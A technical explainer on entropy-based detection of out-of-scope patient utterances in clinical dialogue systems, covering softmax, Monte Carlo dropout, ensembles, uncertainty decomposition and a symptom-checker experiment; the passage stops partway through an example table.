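# Entropy-based detection of out-of-scope patient utterances in clinical dialogue systems

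## How an intent classifier handles a sentence it was not trained for

Clinical dialogue systems exchange typed or spoken sentences with patients to check symptoms, book appointments or follow up after an operation. Many can act on only a fixed list of meanings, called intents, such as "reports knee pain". An intent classifier assigns each utterance, meaning one turn of what the patient types or says, to one of these intents. Patients do not know the list, and some eventually ask for something that is not on it. An ordinary classifier assigns such an out-of-scope utterance to an intent anyway. Entropy-based detection guards against this error by measuring how widely the classifier's predicted probability is spread over the intents (its entropy) and flagging the utterance if the spread is large. The system can then ask a question or call in a clinician before it acts on a wrong guess.

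### From the patient's words to the reply

Suppose a patient telephones a symptom checker and says "my knee has hurt since Tuesday". Speech recognition software converts the speech to text, a step that typed systems skip. In the language understanding stage, the intent classifier picks an intent, here "reports knee pain", and a second model extracts details called slots, here the day the pain began. The dialogue manager receives both, keeps a record of what the conversation has established, and selects the next action, perhaps a question about swelling. A last component puts that action into words, often by filling in a template, and a voice system reads the result aloud.

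*Robust Intent Classification using Bayesian LSTM for Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, Gautam and colleagues, 2022) describes this pipeline for clinical use and warns that errors in language understanding lead to wrong decisions later in the pipeline. This happens because the dialogue manager typically works from the label and the slots, so it has little to check a wrong label against.

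Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) report in *When Patients Cut In* that many clinical voice agents now feed the transcript straight to a large language model, which decides how the dialogue continues. Fixed lists of intents are still in use alongside these models. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) lists 29 intent codes for a deployed assistant that explains checkup results, including one for refusing out-of-scope requests.

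### Logits, softmax and the forced choice

The last layer of a neural intent classifier produces one number for each intent, called a logit. It can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means a better match with what the classifier learned about that intent in training. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of intent i, and the sum runs over all the intents. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The system then picks the intent with the highest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence.

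The following table uses invented logits for a classifier with only three intents: knee pain, headache and cough.

| Utterance | Logits (knee, head, cough) | Probabilities | Intent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my knee has hurt since Tuesday" | 5.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | knee pain |
| "can I move my appointment" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | knee pain |
| "I need a new inhaler" | −5.0, −5.0, −1.0 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | cough |

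Only the first utterance is in scope. The classifier still assigns an intent to the other two, because its probabilities for knee pain, headache and cough must add up to one and it has no "something else" option. If the probability of knee pain falls, the probability of headache or cough must rise.

The inhaler request gets a confidence of 0.96 even though all its logits are low. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to each, giving 5.0, 5.0 and 9.0, leaves the probabilities unchanged. A sentence that matches no intent well, but matches cough less badly than the other intents, can therefore get the same output as a sentence that matches cough strongly.

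Entropy can detect the appointment request, whose probabilities are nearly flat, but not the inhaler request. The safeguard's usefulness depends largely on how many real out-of-scope utterances resemble each request, which cannot be determined from the formula.

Aftab and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 medical symptoms and then gave it everyday questions. It had to choose one of those symptoms for each question, and its choices look arbitrary. It labelled "am i connected to wifi" as "feeling cold", a question about casino odds as "injury from sports", and one about a microwave warranty as "skin issue".

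### Misunderstanding and non-understanding

The consequences of a forced choice depend on whether the system acts on it. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, distinguish misunderstandings, in which the system interprets the user's turn incorrectly, from non-understandings, in which it arrives at no interpretation. The system can detect a non-understanding immediately and ask the user to rephrase, but it processes a misunderstanding as an ordinary turn.

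Bohus and Rudnicky also measured what each kind costs. Volunteers used a telephone system to book conference rooms, and the researchers fitted an equation to 205 of the dialogues. Writing N for the share of turns that were non-understandings and M for the share that were misunderstandings, they obtained:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5.28 − 7.41 N − 16.62 M)))

The weight on misunderstandings is 2.24 times the weight on non-understandings. The equation gives a dialogue with 30% non-understandings and no misunderstandings about a 96% chance of success, compared with about 57% for a dialogue with 30% misunderstandings and no non-understandings. The ratio applies to room booking, and the researchers expect it to vary between domains.

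Misunderstanding a sentence is probably even more harmful, relative to admitting a failure to understand it, in a clinic than elsewhere. A patient who hears "sorry, I did not understand" knows that the message did not get through. If the system misunderstands, the patient may believe that the complaint is on record while the clinician reads a clear record of a different one. This can lead to under-referral, where a patient who needs clinical attention is not sent for it.

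A prototype symptom checker from the University of York covers three symptoms: abdominal pain, flashing lights and visual floaters (specks that drift across the field of vision). Its developer built it with Rasa, an open-source toolkit for dialogue systems. Given the test sentence "I'm worried about some eye discomfort", the classifier labelled it a report of mild pain, and the dialogue manager opened the flashing-lights questionnaire. In the developer's reconstruction, the patient says no when asked about flashing lights, the system records that answer, and the conversation does not return to the eye discomfort. The test script also forced the sentence into one of the available intents, listing flashing lights as the correct one.

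The same prototype also failed on two requests that it did support. When a patient typed "1" to choose abdominal pain, it gave them the flashing-lights questionnaire, with a softmax confidence of 0.51. After finishing with abdominal pain, another patient wrote "Now I want to check flashing lights", and the system recorded flashing lights as one of the patient's symptoms.

Several wrong predictions had confidence scores above 0.5, while many correct ones scored below 0.7, so no single cut-off would have separated them cleanly. The prototype is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, because the developer wrote all the training sentences, only 15 to 20 per intent, and then looked for failures. But it does show how one wrong label becomes a wrong record. The developer interviewed an industry expert, who considered a missed symptom a bigger problem than a falsely recorded one.

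*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence that people act on wrong replies. In the study, 54 people used Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant to resolve medical scenarios, and they settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. An internist and a pharmacist judged that 49 of those actions (29%) could have harmed the patient and that 27 (16%) could have been fatal. These were worst-case ratings, some of the errors were the participants' own, and the assistants are long out of date. The paper also describes a case closer to forced choice. Woebot, a counselling chatbot for depression, asked users to enter their negative thoughts, and it replied to a statement of suicidal intent by saying that the thoughts were "great to work on".

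A safeguard against out-of-scope utterances is meant to turn misunderstandings into non-understandings, but it can also reject correct interpretations. The room-booking system rejected any interpretation whose confidence fell below a preset level, and this raised non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns. About 40% of the rejections Bohus and Rudnicky counted were false alarms, meaning the system had understood the utterance correctly.

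### The kinds of input that cause trouble

Out-of-scope utterances differ in how far they lie from the supported intents. A distant one is about another subject, like the microwave warranty. A near one concerns the right subject but matches no intent, like the eye discomfort above or Aftab and colleagues' example of a patient who asks a COVID symptom checker about diabetes symptoms. Bohus and Rudnicky made a similar distinction in 2005, between asking a room-booking system about the weather and asking it whether a room has windows. Nearly all the unsupported requests in their data were near, which they attributed to the scripted tasks that kept volunteers on the subject. Patients probably stay on the subject too, because someone who opens a symptom checker usually has a symptom in mind.

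Some in-scope sentences are still hard to classify. "I feel a burning sensation in my shoulder muscle" could be shoulder pain or muscle pain, and the 25-symptom classifier has an intent for each. Other utterances carry several intents. If a patient says "I have a headache and my chest hurts", a system that accepts one label per utterance will drop one of the complaints, possibly the urgent one. Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so a sentence that fits two intents well can produce the same even split, and the same high entropy, as a sentence that fits neither.

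Speech recognition adds errors of its own, some of which look wrong in the transcript. In a German smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people, the recogniser turned "Puls messen" (measure pulse) into "Pultmessen", which is not a word. Other errors produce normal sentences. In *WER is Unaware*, a study of transcription errors in patient conversations, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) warn of a substitution that turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding". An intent classifier has only the text to work from, so it may be quite certain about the second sentence, and rightly so given that text, even though the recogniser has already changed the patient's meaning.

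The smartwatch assistant also gives a rare count of what such inputs look like in daily use. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, collected six months of utterances for which its intent classifier fell below a confidence threshold. These made up 6–7% of all requests. After removing duplicates and replies given in mid-dialogue, the researchers sorted 3,030 of them by hand:

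| What the flagged utterance was | Share |
|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the assistant, or background noise | 70.6% |
| A clear request for something the assistant could do | 24.1% |
| A clear request for something it could not do | 3.4% |
| Too vague to act on | 1.7% |
| Several intents at once | 0.2% |

The threshold flagged seven times as many supported requests as clear requests for an unsupported function, the standard example of an out-of-scope utterance. Because the collection holds only flagged utterances, it contains none that the assistant misclassified with high confidence, and it can't show how many out-of-scope requests the threshold missed. Schneider and colleagues regard such misses as the high-risk error for their users. Asking a clarifying question about a valid request adds one turn to the conversation.

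### Why out-of-scope is not the same as out-of-distribution

Much of the research on this problem uses the statistical term out-of-distribution for any input unlike the training data. Out-of-scope and out-of-distribution inputs overlap, but each category contains cases the other lacks. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) helps separate them by dividing the features of a text into semantic features, which bear on the correct label, and background features such as style or genre, which do not. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the style or setting but not the classes.

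An out-of-scope utterance is a semantic shift, meaning that its intent is not among those the classifier was trained to recognize. If a patient types "knee proper killing me since tues" to a classifier trained on tidy sentences, the message is a background shift. The wording is unfamiliar, but the intent is one the classifier was trained to recognize, so the system should act on it.

Classifiers often cope with background shift. Arora and colleagues trained one to tell positive from negative film reviews. It was right 93.8% of the time on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of local businesses, which were not in its training data. A detector that rejected all unfamiliar text would have discarded the correct answers on business reviews. But on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the source of the sentences changed.

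In a clinic, a detector that responds to unusual style will tend to flag patients whose language differs from the training data, including non-native speakers, even when their requests are ordinary. It may also fail to flag a fluent, conventional sentence about a symptom the system does not cover.

### The CLINC150 dataset

Testing a detector requires utterances known to be out-of-scope, which are laborious to collect. A common source is CLINC150. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues built it by paying online workers to write short requests to an imaginary assistant (*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, 2019). The dataset has 22,500 in-scope queries, 150 for each of 150 intents, plus 1,200 that fit none of them.

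| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope queries | 15,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Out-of-scope queries | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Workers wrote some of the out-of-scope queries by mistake, when a query meant for one of the intents matched none of them. They wrote the rest in response to prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the queries collected with those prompts were out-of-scope, so people who knew the intent list well had to check them. Because the same method produced both sets, the out-of-scope queries resemble the in-scope ones in style and often in topic. For example, "create a contact labeled mom" is out-of-scope, while "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in-scope. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) therefore treats the dataset as a case of semantic shift. *Agentic Clustering*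 (2026) used all 5,500 of the dataset's test queries.

CLINC150's ten subject areas range from banking and travel to cooking and small talk, and none of them is medicine. How near a query is to being in scope depends on the list of intents, so a query that is hard for an assistant built on CLINC150 can be easy for a symptom checker. For example, a query about the contact labelled "mom" is close to the assistant's intents but far from the symptom checker's. High scores on these queries are therefore little evidence of how well a system would handle a patient who describes an unsupported symptom.

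Larson and colleagues also tried to avoid the forced choice by adding a 151st intent for everything else, with out-of-scope queries as its training examples. They tested several classifiers, including BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words and then adapted to the task. With 100 out-of-scope examples, BERT labelled 96.9% of in-scope queries correctly and recognised 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. With 250 examples, it recognised 59.2% of out-of-scope queries.

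## Computing the entropy of a prediction

Predictive entropy uses only the probabilities that the classifier already produces, so it requires no out-of-scope training examples. A classifier with an extra intent for utterances that fit no other intent does require them.

### The formula and its range

For a classifier that gives intent i the probability pᵢ, the entropy is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over all K intents, and an intent with probability zero adds nothing to it. If one intent has probability 1, the entropy is zero. The entropy reaches its maximum, log K, when every intent has probability 1/K.

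The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For 25 intents, the maximum entropy is 3.22 nats or 4.64 bits. The units are easy to mix up. If a developer chooses a threshold of 1.5 bits and the software applies it to scores in nats, the system fails to flag every utterance that scores between 1.04 and 1.5 nats.

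The three invented utterances from the previous section, for a classifier with the intents knee pain, headache and cough, have these entropies:

| Utterance | Softmax confidence | Entropy (nats, maximum 1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| "my knee has hurt since Tuesday" | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| "can I move my appointment" | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| "I need a new inhaler" | 0.96 | 0.18 |

The appointment request scores almost exactly the maximum, and the inhaler request barely more than the knee complaint.

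Some papers instead measure how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) note in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* that this score is equivalent to entropy up to a constant. The entropy equals log K minus the divergence, so ranking utterances from highest to lowest entropy gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest divergence.

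### How entropy differs from softmax confidence

Softmax confidence looks only at the highest probability. Entropy also depends on how the classifier distributes the rest. With 25 intents:

| Probabilities | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on each of two intents, 0 on the others | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 on one intent, the rest spread evenly over 24 | 0.50 | 2.28 |
| 0.6 on one intent, the rest spread evenly over 24 | 0.60 | 1.94 |

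The top two rows have the same confidence, although they describe different situations. The 0.5/0.5 split might come from the patient with "a burning sensation in my shoulder muscle", where the classifier has narrowed the meaning to shoulder pain or muscle pain. In the middle row, the classifier weakly favours one meaning and hasn't ruled out any of the others.

The two scores can also rank utterances in opposite orders. The bottom row has higher confidence than the top row but also much higher entropy. A rule that flags confidence below 0.55 would flag the shoulder sentence and accept the bottom row, while a rule that flags entropy above 1 nat would do the reverse.

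With only two intents, entropy and the larger probability rank utterances by uncertainty in the same order. The two probabilities sum to one, so entropy falls steadily as the larger one rises from 0.5 to 1. A yes/no classifier therefore gains nothing from using entropy instead of the larger probability.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so neither score reflects how low the logits were for the inhaler request. Energy and distance scores use the logits or the network's internal representation instead. A later section compares them with entropy.

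### Monte Carlo dropout

One pass through a network gives one set of probabilities, with no sign of whether a slightly different network would have agreed. Monte Carlo dropout finds out by making random changes to the network. Dropout itself is a training technique. At each training step it sets a random share of the network's units to zero, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Software normally turns it off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

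1. Train the classifier with dropout in the usual way.
2. Keep dropout on when a patient's utterance arrives.
3. Pass the utterance through the network T times. Each pass switches off a different random set of units and produces its own softmax probabilities.
4. Average the T sets of probabilities, intent by intent.
5. Take the intent with the highest average as the prediction, and the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score.

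Suppose the inhaler request goes through four passes, with these invented results:

| Pass | Knee | Head | Cough | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Average of the four | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.04 |

Each pass puts most of its probability on one intent, but that intent differs between passes. The average is therefore close to flat, and its entropy of 1.04 nats would trigger a flag, while the ordinary prediction's entropy of 0.18 would not. This works only if the passes differ. If all four had given cough a probability of 0.96, the average would have given it 0.96 too, and its entropy would have been low.

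Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation*, measured the effect on CLINC150, training only on in-scope queries. They reported the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Subtracting it from log 150, which is 5.01 nats, gives the average entropy:

| Passes | In-scope queries (nats) | Out-of-scope queries (nats) |
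|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.77 |

Averaging raised the entropy of both groups, but by about three times as much for the out-of-scope queries. Most of the change came in the first ten passes.

How much Monte Carlo dropout improved detection depended on the uncertainty score. Wu and colleagues measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged queries that are out-of-scope with the share of out-of-scope queries that the system flags. On a recurrent network, Monte Carlo dropout raised F1 from 50.1 to 70.1 for softmax confidence, but only from 68.1 to 72.0 for entropy. With BERT, the gain for entropy was also about four points. Computing entropy from a single pass therefore gives most of the benefit on this dataset.

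The extra passes added little time in this experiment. A run took 240 seconds with one pass, 252 with 100 and 388 with 1,000, so most of the one-pass run must have been spent on work that the extra passes did not repeat. A system that sends each utterance through an entire large network 100 times would need far more computation, although it can run the passes in parallel.

### The Bayesian reading of dropout

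Averaging over random versions of a network may look like a trick, but it has a theoretical justification in Bayesian statistics, which treats the network's weights as unknown quantities. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and they may disagree about a new sentence. An ideal prediction would average over all of them, giving more influence to settings that the data support:

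p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the utterance, y the intent, D the training data and w the weights. The posterior, p(w | D), is the probability of the weights given the data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, replaced the posterior with a simpler distribution, in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero. Sampling from this distribution gives the same thinned networks as dropout. They showed that training with dropout minimises the KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, an established probabilistic model. Each of the T passes therefore uses one sample from the simpler distribution, and the average of their outputs estimates the integral.

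Under this interpretation, the passes give different predictions where the training data do not determine the answer, which makes the differences useful for detecting unfamiliar sentences. The method also works without retraining on networks that already use dropout. However, the proof assumes dropout before every weight layer, so it does not directly cover a classifier with dropout only near its output.

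Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) reject this interpretation in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*. Dropout can only set some of the trained weights to zero, so it puts all its probability on a finite set of networks. In one test, they generated data from a known model with ten weights. Dropout could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the fitted model, and none matched the true one, which therefore had zero probability under dropout. The exact posterior was a single smooth peak, so the scatter in the dropout networks' predictions came from the design of the method, not from what the data left uncertain.

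The amount of disagreement is also partly the developer's choice. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the variance of the output for the simplest possible case, a single-layer linear network with K weights (K here counts weights, not intents) and dropout rate d, trained to predict values with mean ȳ:

Var = K d (1 − d) ȳ² / (K − K d + d)²

Neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the data appears in the formula, so more data do not make the network any more certain. The researchers trained networks with 500 weights on two datasets, one much noisier than the other, and found that changing the dropout rate affected the variance far more than changing the noise. The measured variances for the two datasets were 0.058 and 0.076 at a dropout rate of 0.2, and 0.214 and 0.249 at a rate of 0.5.

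In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether uncertainty grows away from the training data, which is the property that matters most for detection. They fitted curves to points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The uncertainty from dropout stayed roughly constant everywhere, and began to resemble the other two only when the researchers combined networks trained from different random starting points.

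These are small regression problems, where the network predicts a number, and intent classifiers may behave differently. Wu and colleagues found that dropout passes disagree more on out-of-scope queries, at least on CLINC150. But given the objections, theory does not guarantee this, so a developer has to measure whether unfamiliar complaints get high scores and cannot assume they will because the method is Bayesian.

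### Deep ensembles

Instead of disturbing one network, a developer can train several. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training M copies of a network, with five as the recommended default. All copies train on the same data, but each starts with different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The system averages their probabilities and computes the entropy of the average, as with dropout passes. Giving each network its own random sample of the data made the results worse, because each then saw fewer distinct examples.

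They also offered a simpler explanation of why dropout works, which is that a dropout network behaves like an ensemble whose members share weights. They found this more plausible than the Bayesian explanation when the dropout rate has not been tuned to the data.

The members of a real ensemble differ more than the networks produced by dropout. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain that networks with different starting points tend to settle on distinct solutions, while dropout produces variations on one solution. They conclude that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, and that ensembles generally detect out-of-distribution inputs better. However, they also report that other methods can recover much of the benefit with fewer computing resources, and that the advantage shrinks once the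 individual networks have well-calibrated probabilities.

Wu and colleagues saw the same effect in an intent classifier. Four copies trained from different starting points gave completely different probabilities for one out-of-scope query, and their average was close to uniform. They still chose dropout, because of the cost of training several models. The two methods put their costs in different places:

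| | Networks to train | Networks to store | Passes per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | T, often 10 to 100 |
| Deep ensemble | M, often 5 | M | M |

An ensemble of five classifiers can therefore answer a patient with less computation than 100 dropout passes. It mainly requires more training and memory, and the developer must train all five classifiers again whenever the system is retrained. Many intent classifiers are small enough that this is a minor burden, but five full copies of a classifier built on a large pretrained model may be impractical.

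### Splitting the entropy into two parts

Several passes, or several networks, contain more information than their average. The average can be flat because the passes disagree, or because each pass is itself undecided. A short derivation separates the two. Let pₜ be the probabilities from pass t, and p̄ their average over T passes. By definition:

H(p̄) = −Σᵢ p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ pₜᵢ log p̄ᵢ

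Replacing log p̄ᵢ with log pₜᵢ − log(pₜᵢ / p̄ᵢ) gives:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + (1/T) Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ p̄)

The left side is the total entropy, the score that Monte Carlo dropout produces. The term with H(pₜ) on the right is the average entropy of the individual passes. The remaining term is the average KL divergence of each pass from the mean prediction, which is zero only if all the passes agree. It is called mutual information because it measures how much one would learn about the predicted intent from knowing which pass made the prediction.

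Two passes over two intents show the extremes:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete disagreement | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the total entropy is the same. For the four passes on the inhaler request, the average entropy is 0.40 nats and the mutual information is 0.63 nats, so most of the total entropy comes from disagreement between the passes.

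The usual interpretation treats average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty (real ambiguity in the input) and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge). If this were right, a clinical system could use the two measures to tell ambiguous utterances from out-of-scope ones and respond to each accordingly. The utterance about the burning shoulder muscle is ambiguous, so the system should ask which of two complaints the patient means. The inhaler request lies outside what the classifier has learned, so asking the patient to choose between its intents would not help.

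### Does the split separate ignorance from ambiguity?

Researchers agree on the algebra but not on how to interpret it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance. If a model with two classes has learned nothing, every probability from 0 to 1 for the first class is equally plausible. The total entropy is 1 bit, of which mutual information accounts for only 0.28 and the average entropy for 0.72. Now suppose the model has learned that this probability is either 0 or 1, with both equally plausible. It has learned much more than the first model, but its mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value.

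Their experiments with image classifiers showed similar problems. As they added training data, the average entropy fell in three of four combinations of dataset and method, although the images were no less ambiguous. They also trained a classifier on tall and wide rectangles and showed it random polygons. With an ensemble, both parts of the entropy rose. With a Laplace approximation, which samples weights from a bell curve around those of a single trained network, nearly all of the rise was in mutual information. The polygons were equally unfamiliar to both, so the share of uncertainty attributed to ignorance depended on the method.

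*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes the problem to how people interpret the two terms. A developer wants to know how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited training data and how much would remain. The split computed from a finite dataset only estimates these quantities, and the estimates can be very inaccurate. The paper does defend using mutual information to choose which new examples to label, because it approximates how much information the next label would provide about the model's parameters.

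Using few passes also imposes arithmetical limits. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of passes or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With five networks and 25 intents, it can reach at most 1.61 nats, half the maximum total entropy. Mutual information and average entropy also constrain each other when the average entropy is below log 2 divided by the number of passes, which is 0.14 nats for five passes. Below that threshold, some combinations of the two are impossible, and for the most confident predictions the average entropy has to exceed the mutual information. The researchers proved where this boundary lies for two classes, and their simulations support it for more.

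Confident predictions are common in large networks, so the problem gets worse with size. In Christensen and colleagues' image experiments, mutual information shrank to about 20% of the total entropy in the largest models. When they withheld three classes from training, average entropy often detected these classes better than mutual information did, although mutual information should have been the better detector of unknown classes.

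Others report equally poor results. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), which used disagreement between human annotators as its measure of real ambiguity, found that the two estimators underperform in practice. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that estimates of lack of knowledge become nearly random when the data contain real ambiguity. It splits the variance of each class instead:

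p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + variance of pₜ across passes

This version avoids the formal defects that Wimmer and colleagues identified. It separates the two extreme cases above in the same way as the entropy split. The total is 0.25 in both, all of it disagreement in one case and all of it indecision in the other. Like the entropy split, it misses errors when the passes agree on a wrong intent, because they then show no variance.

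Total entropy is the more defensible trigger for a safety monitor, because an out-of-scope sentence can raise either part of it, and in both cases the system should not act on the label. Wimmer and colleagues, despite their criticism, found that total entropy behaved fairly sensibly. Mutual information might still help to choose between two clarifying questions, but only after tests on the system's own utterances.

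### Why a threshold does not transfer between models

An entropy of 1 nat has no fixed meaning. It depends on several settings that have nothing to do with the patient's sentence.

One is temperature, a number τ that divides every logit before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

A temperature τ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Developers use temperature scaling to correct overconfidence, choosing the τ that makes the probabilities best match the classifier's actual accuracy on held-out data. Scaling doesn't change the order of the intents, so the predicted intent stays the same. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this corrects confidence on familiar inputs but does not by itself enable the model to detect unfamiliar ones.

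Temperature scaling changes the entropies. At τ = 2, the entropy of the knee complaint rises from 0.15 to 0.62 nats, which puts it above a threshold of 0.5, so it is now flagged. Temperature can even reverse which of two utterances has the higher entropy. With 25 intents, an even split between two of them has an entropy of 0.69 nats at any temperature. A prediction with 0.9 on one intent and the rest spread evenly has a slightly lower entropy of 0.64 before scaling, but 2.64 at τ = 2. A developer who recalibrates a classifier therefore has to set the threshold again, and may find that different utterances are flagged.

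Raising the dropout rate has a similar effect, since it disturbs the network more and tends to flatten the average. Aftab and colleagues used a rate of 70% for their symptom classifier, compared with 10% or 20% in Gal and Ghahramani's experiments with curves. Wu and colleagues also got their best results at 70%. With softmax confidence and 100 passes, their F1 rose from 60.8 at 30% dropout to 70.1 at 70%, then fell to 69.0 at 80%. A rate that works well for detection with one network may not suit another, and the range of scores changes with the rate.

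Christensen and colleagues show that the entropy of an average over few passes is, on average, too low, and that the error shrinks as passes are added. In Wu and colleagues' data, the entropy of the typical out-of-scope query rose by 0.32 nats between 10 and 100 passes. A developer who tunes a threshold with 100 passes and then deploys the system with 10 to save time will therefore miss more out-of-scope utterances.

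Finally, the maximum entropy depends on the number of intents, K. It equals log K, which is 1.10 nats for three intents, 3.22 for 25 and 5.01 for the 150 in CLINC150, so a threshold of 1.5 nats could never flag anything in a system with three. Dividing by log K puts every score between 0 and 1 but does not make scores comparable between systems with different numbers of intents. The same even split between two intents scores 0.63 with three intents, 0.22 with 25 and 0.14 with 150. Adding one new symptom to a working system also changes the scores of existing sentences, because the new intent takes a share of the probability and the developer has to retrain the network.

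## What the symptom-checker experiment showed

Researchers at the University of York tested this kind of entropy score on the clinical intent classifier that labelled a question about wifi as "feeling cold". Aftab and colleagues published the experiment in 2022. Aftab (2025) reported the same results in a doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, and drew stronger conclusions from them. Entropy averaged about twenty times higher for everyday questions than for descriptions of symptoms. This is good evidence that entropy responds to a complete change of subject, but it does not show how many utterances a safeguard would flag wrongly or miss.

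### The classifier and its two test sets

The in-scope data came from "Medical Speech, Transcription, and Intent", a public dataset in which crowd workers describe common symptoms. It has 6,661 utterances, each labelled with one of 25 intents, such as "knee pain" or "blurry vision". The researchers used only the text, which they converted to lower case and stripped of punctuation. They put 5,661 utterances in the training set and 1,000 in the test set.

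The classifier is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It represents each word by 50 numbers and the whole sentence by 64, then passes those 64 through a layer of 256 units to produce the 25 logits. Dropout is applied inside the LSTM and after the 256-unit layer, at a rate of 70%. Within a single pass, it switches off the same LSTM units at every word. Each test utterance went through the network 100 times, and its score was the entropy of the probabilities averaged over those passes.

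Aftab and colleagues chose the 70% dropout rate because it gave the best accuracy and a robust uncertainty signal. They describe no validation set, and the training and test sets together include all 6,661 utterances. If they compared dropout rates on the test set, the results will look somewhat better than they should.

For out-of-scope input they used the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries from CLINC150.

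### Accuracy and entropy

The classifier labelled 99.4% of the in-scope test utterances correctly, which means it made six errors. The figures for each intent show that it missed three of 50 stomach aches and one case each of muscle pain, internal pain and a skin issue. It also gave the label "internal pain" wrongly three times. The researchers did not report the entropies of these six errors, which would have shown whether the score can catch misread symptoms as well as unsupported requests. (The thesis reprints the table with different counts for nine intents. They add up to 986, whereas the counts in the 2022 paper add up to 1,000.)

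Mean entropy was 0.098 for the in-scope utterances and 2.025 for the out-of-scope queries. The researchers also published five randomly selected examples from each set:

| Utterance | Entropy | Intent chosen | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my head is so heavy cant think normally" | 0.029 | head ache | yes |
| "i feel a burning sensation in my shoulder muscle" | 0.055 | muscle pain | yes |
| "i can hardly breathe" | 0.071 | hard to breath | yes |
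| "i have internal pain whenever i come down with a cold" | 0.327 | internal pain | yes |
| "when i'm awake in the morning i feel strange and have vertigo" | 0.507 | feeling dizzy | yes |
| "am i connected to wifi" | 1.057 | feeling cold | no |
| "how much time do i have left on my 0 apr" | 1.110 | shoulder pain | no |
| "what casino game has the best odds" | 1.862 | injury from sports | no |
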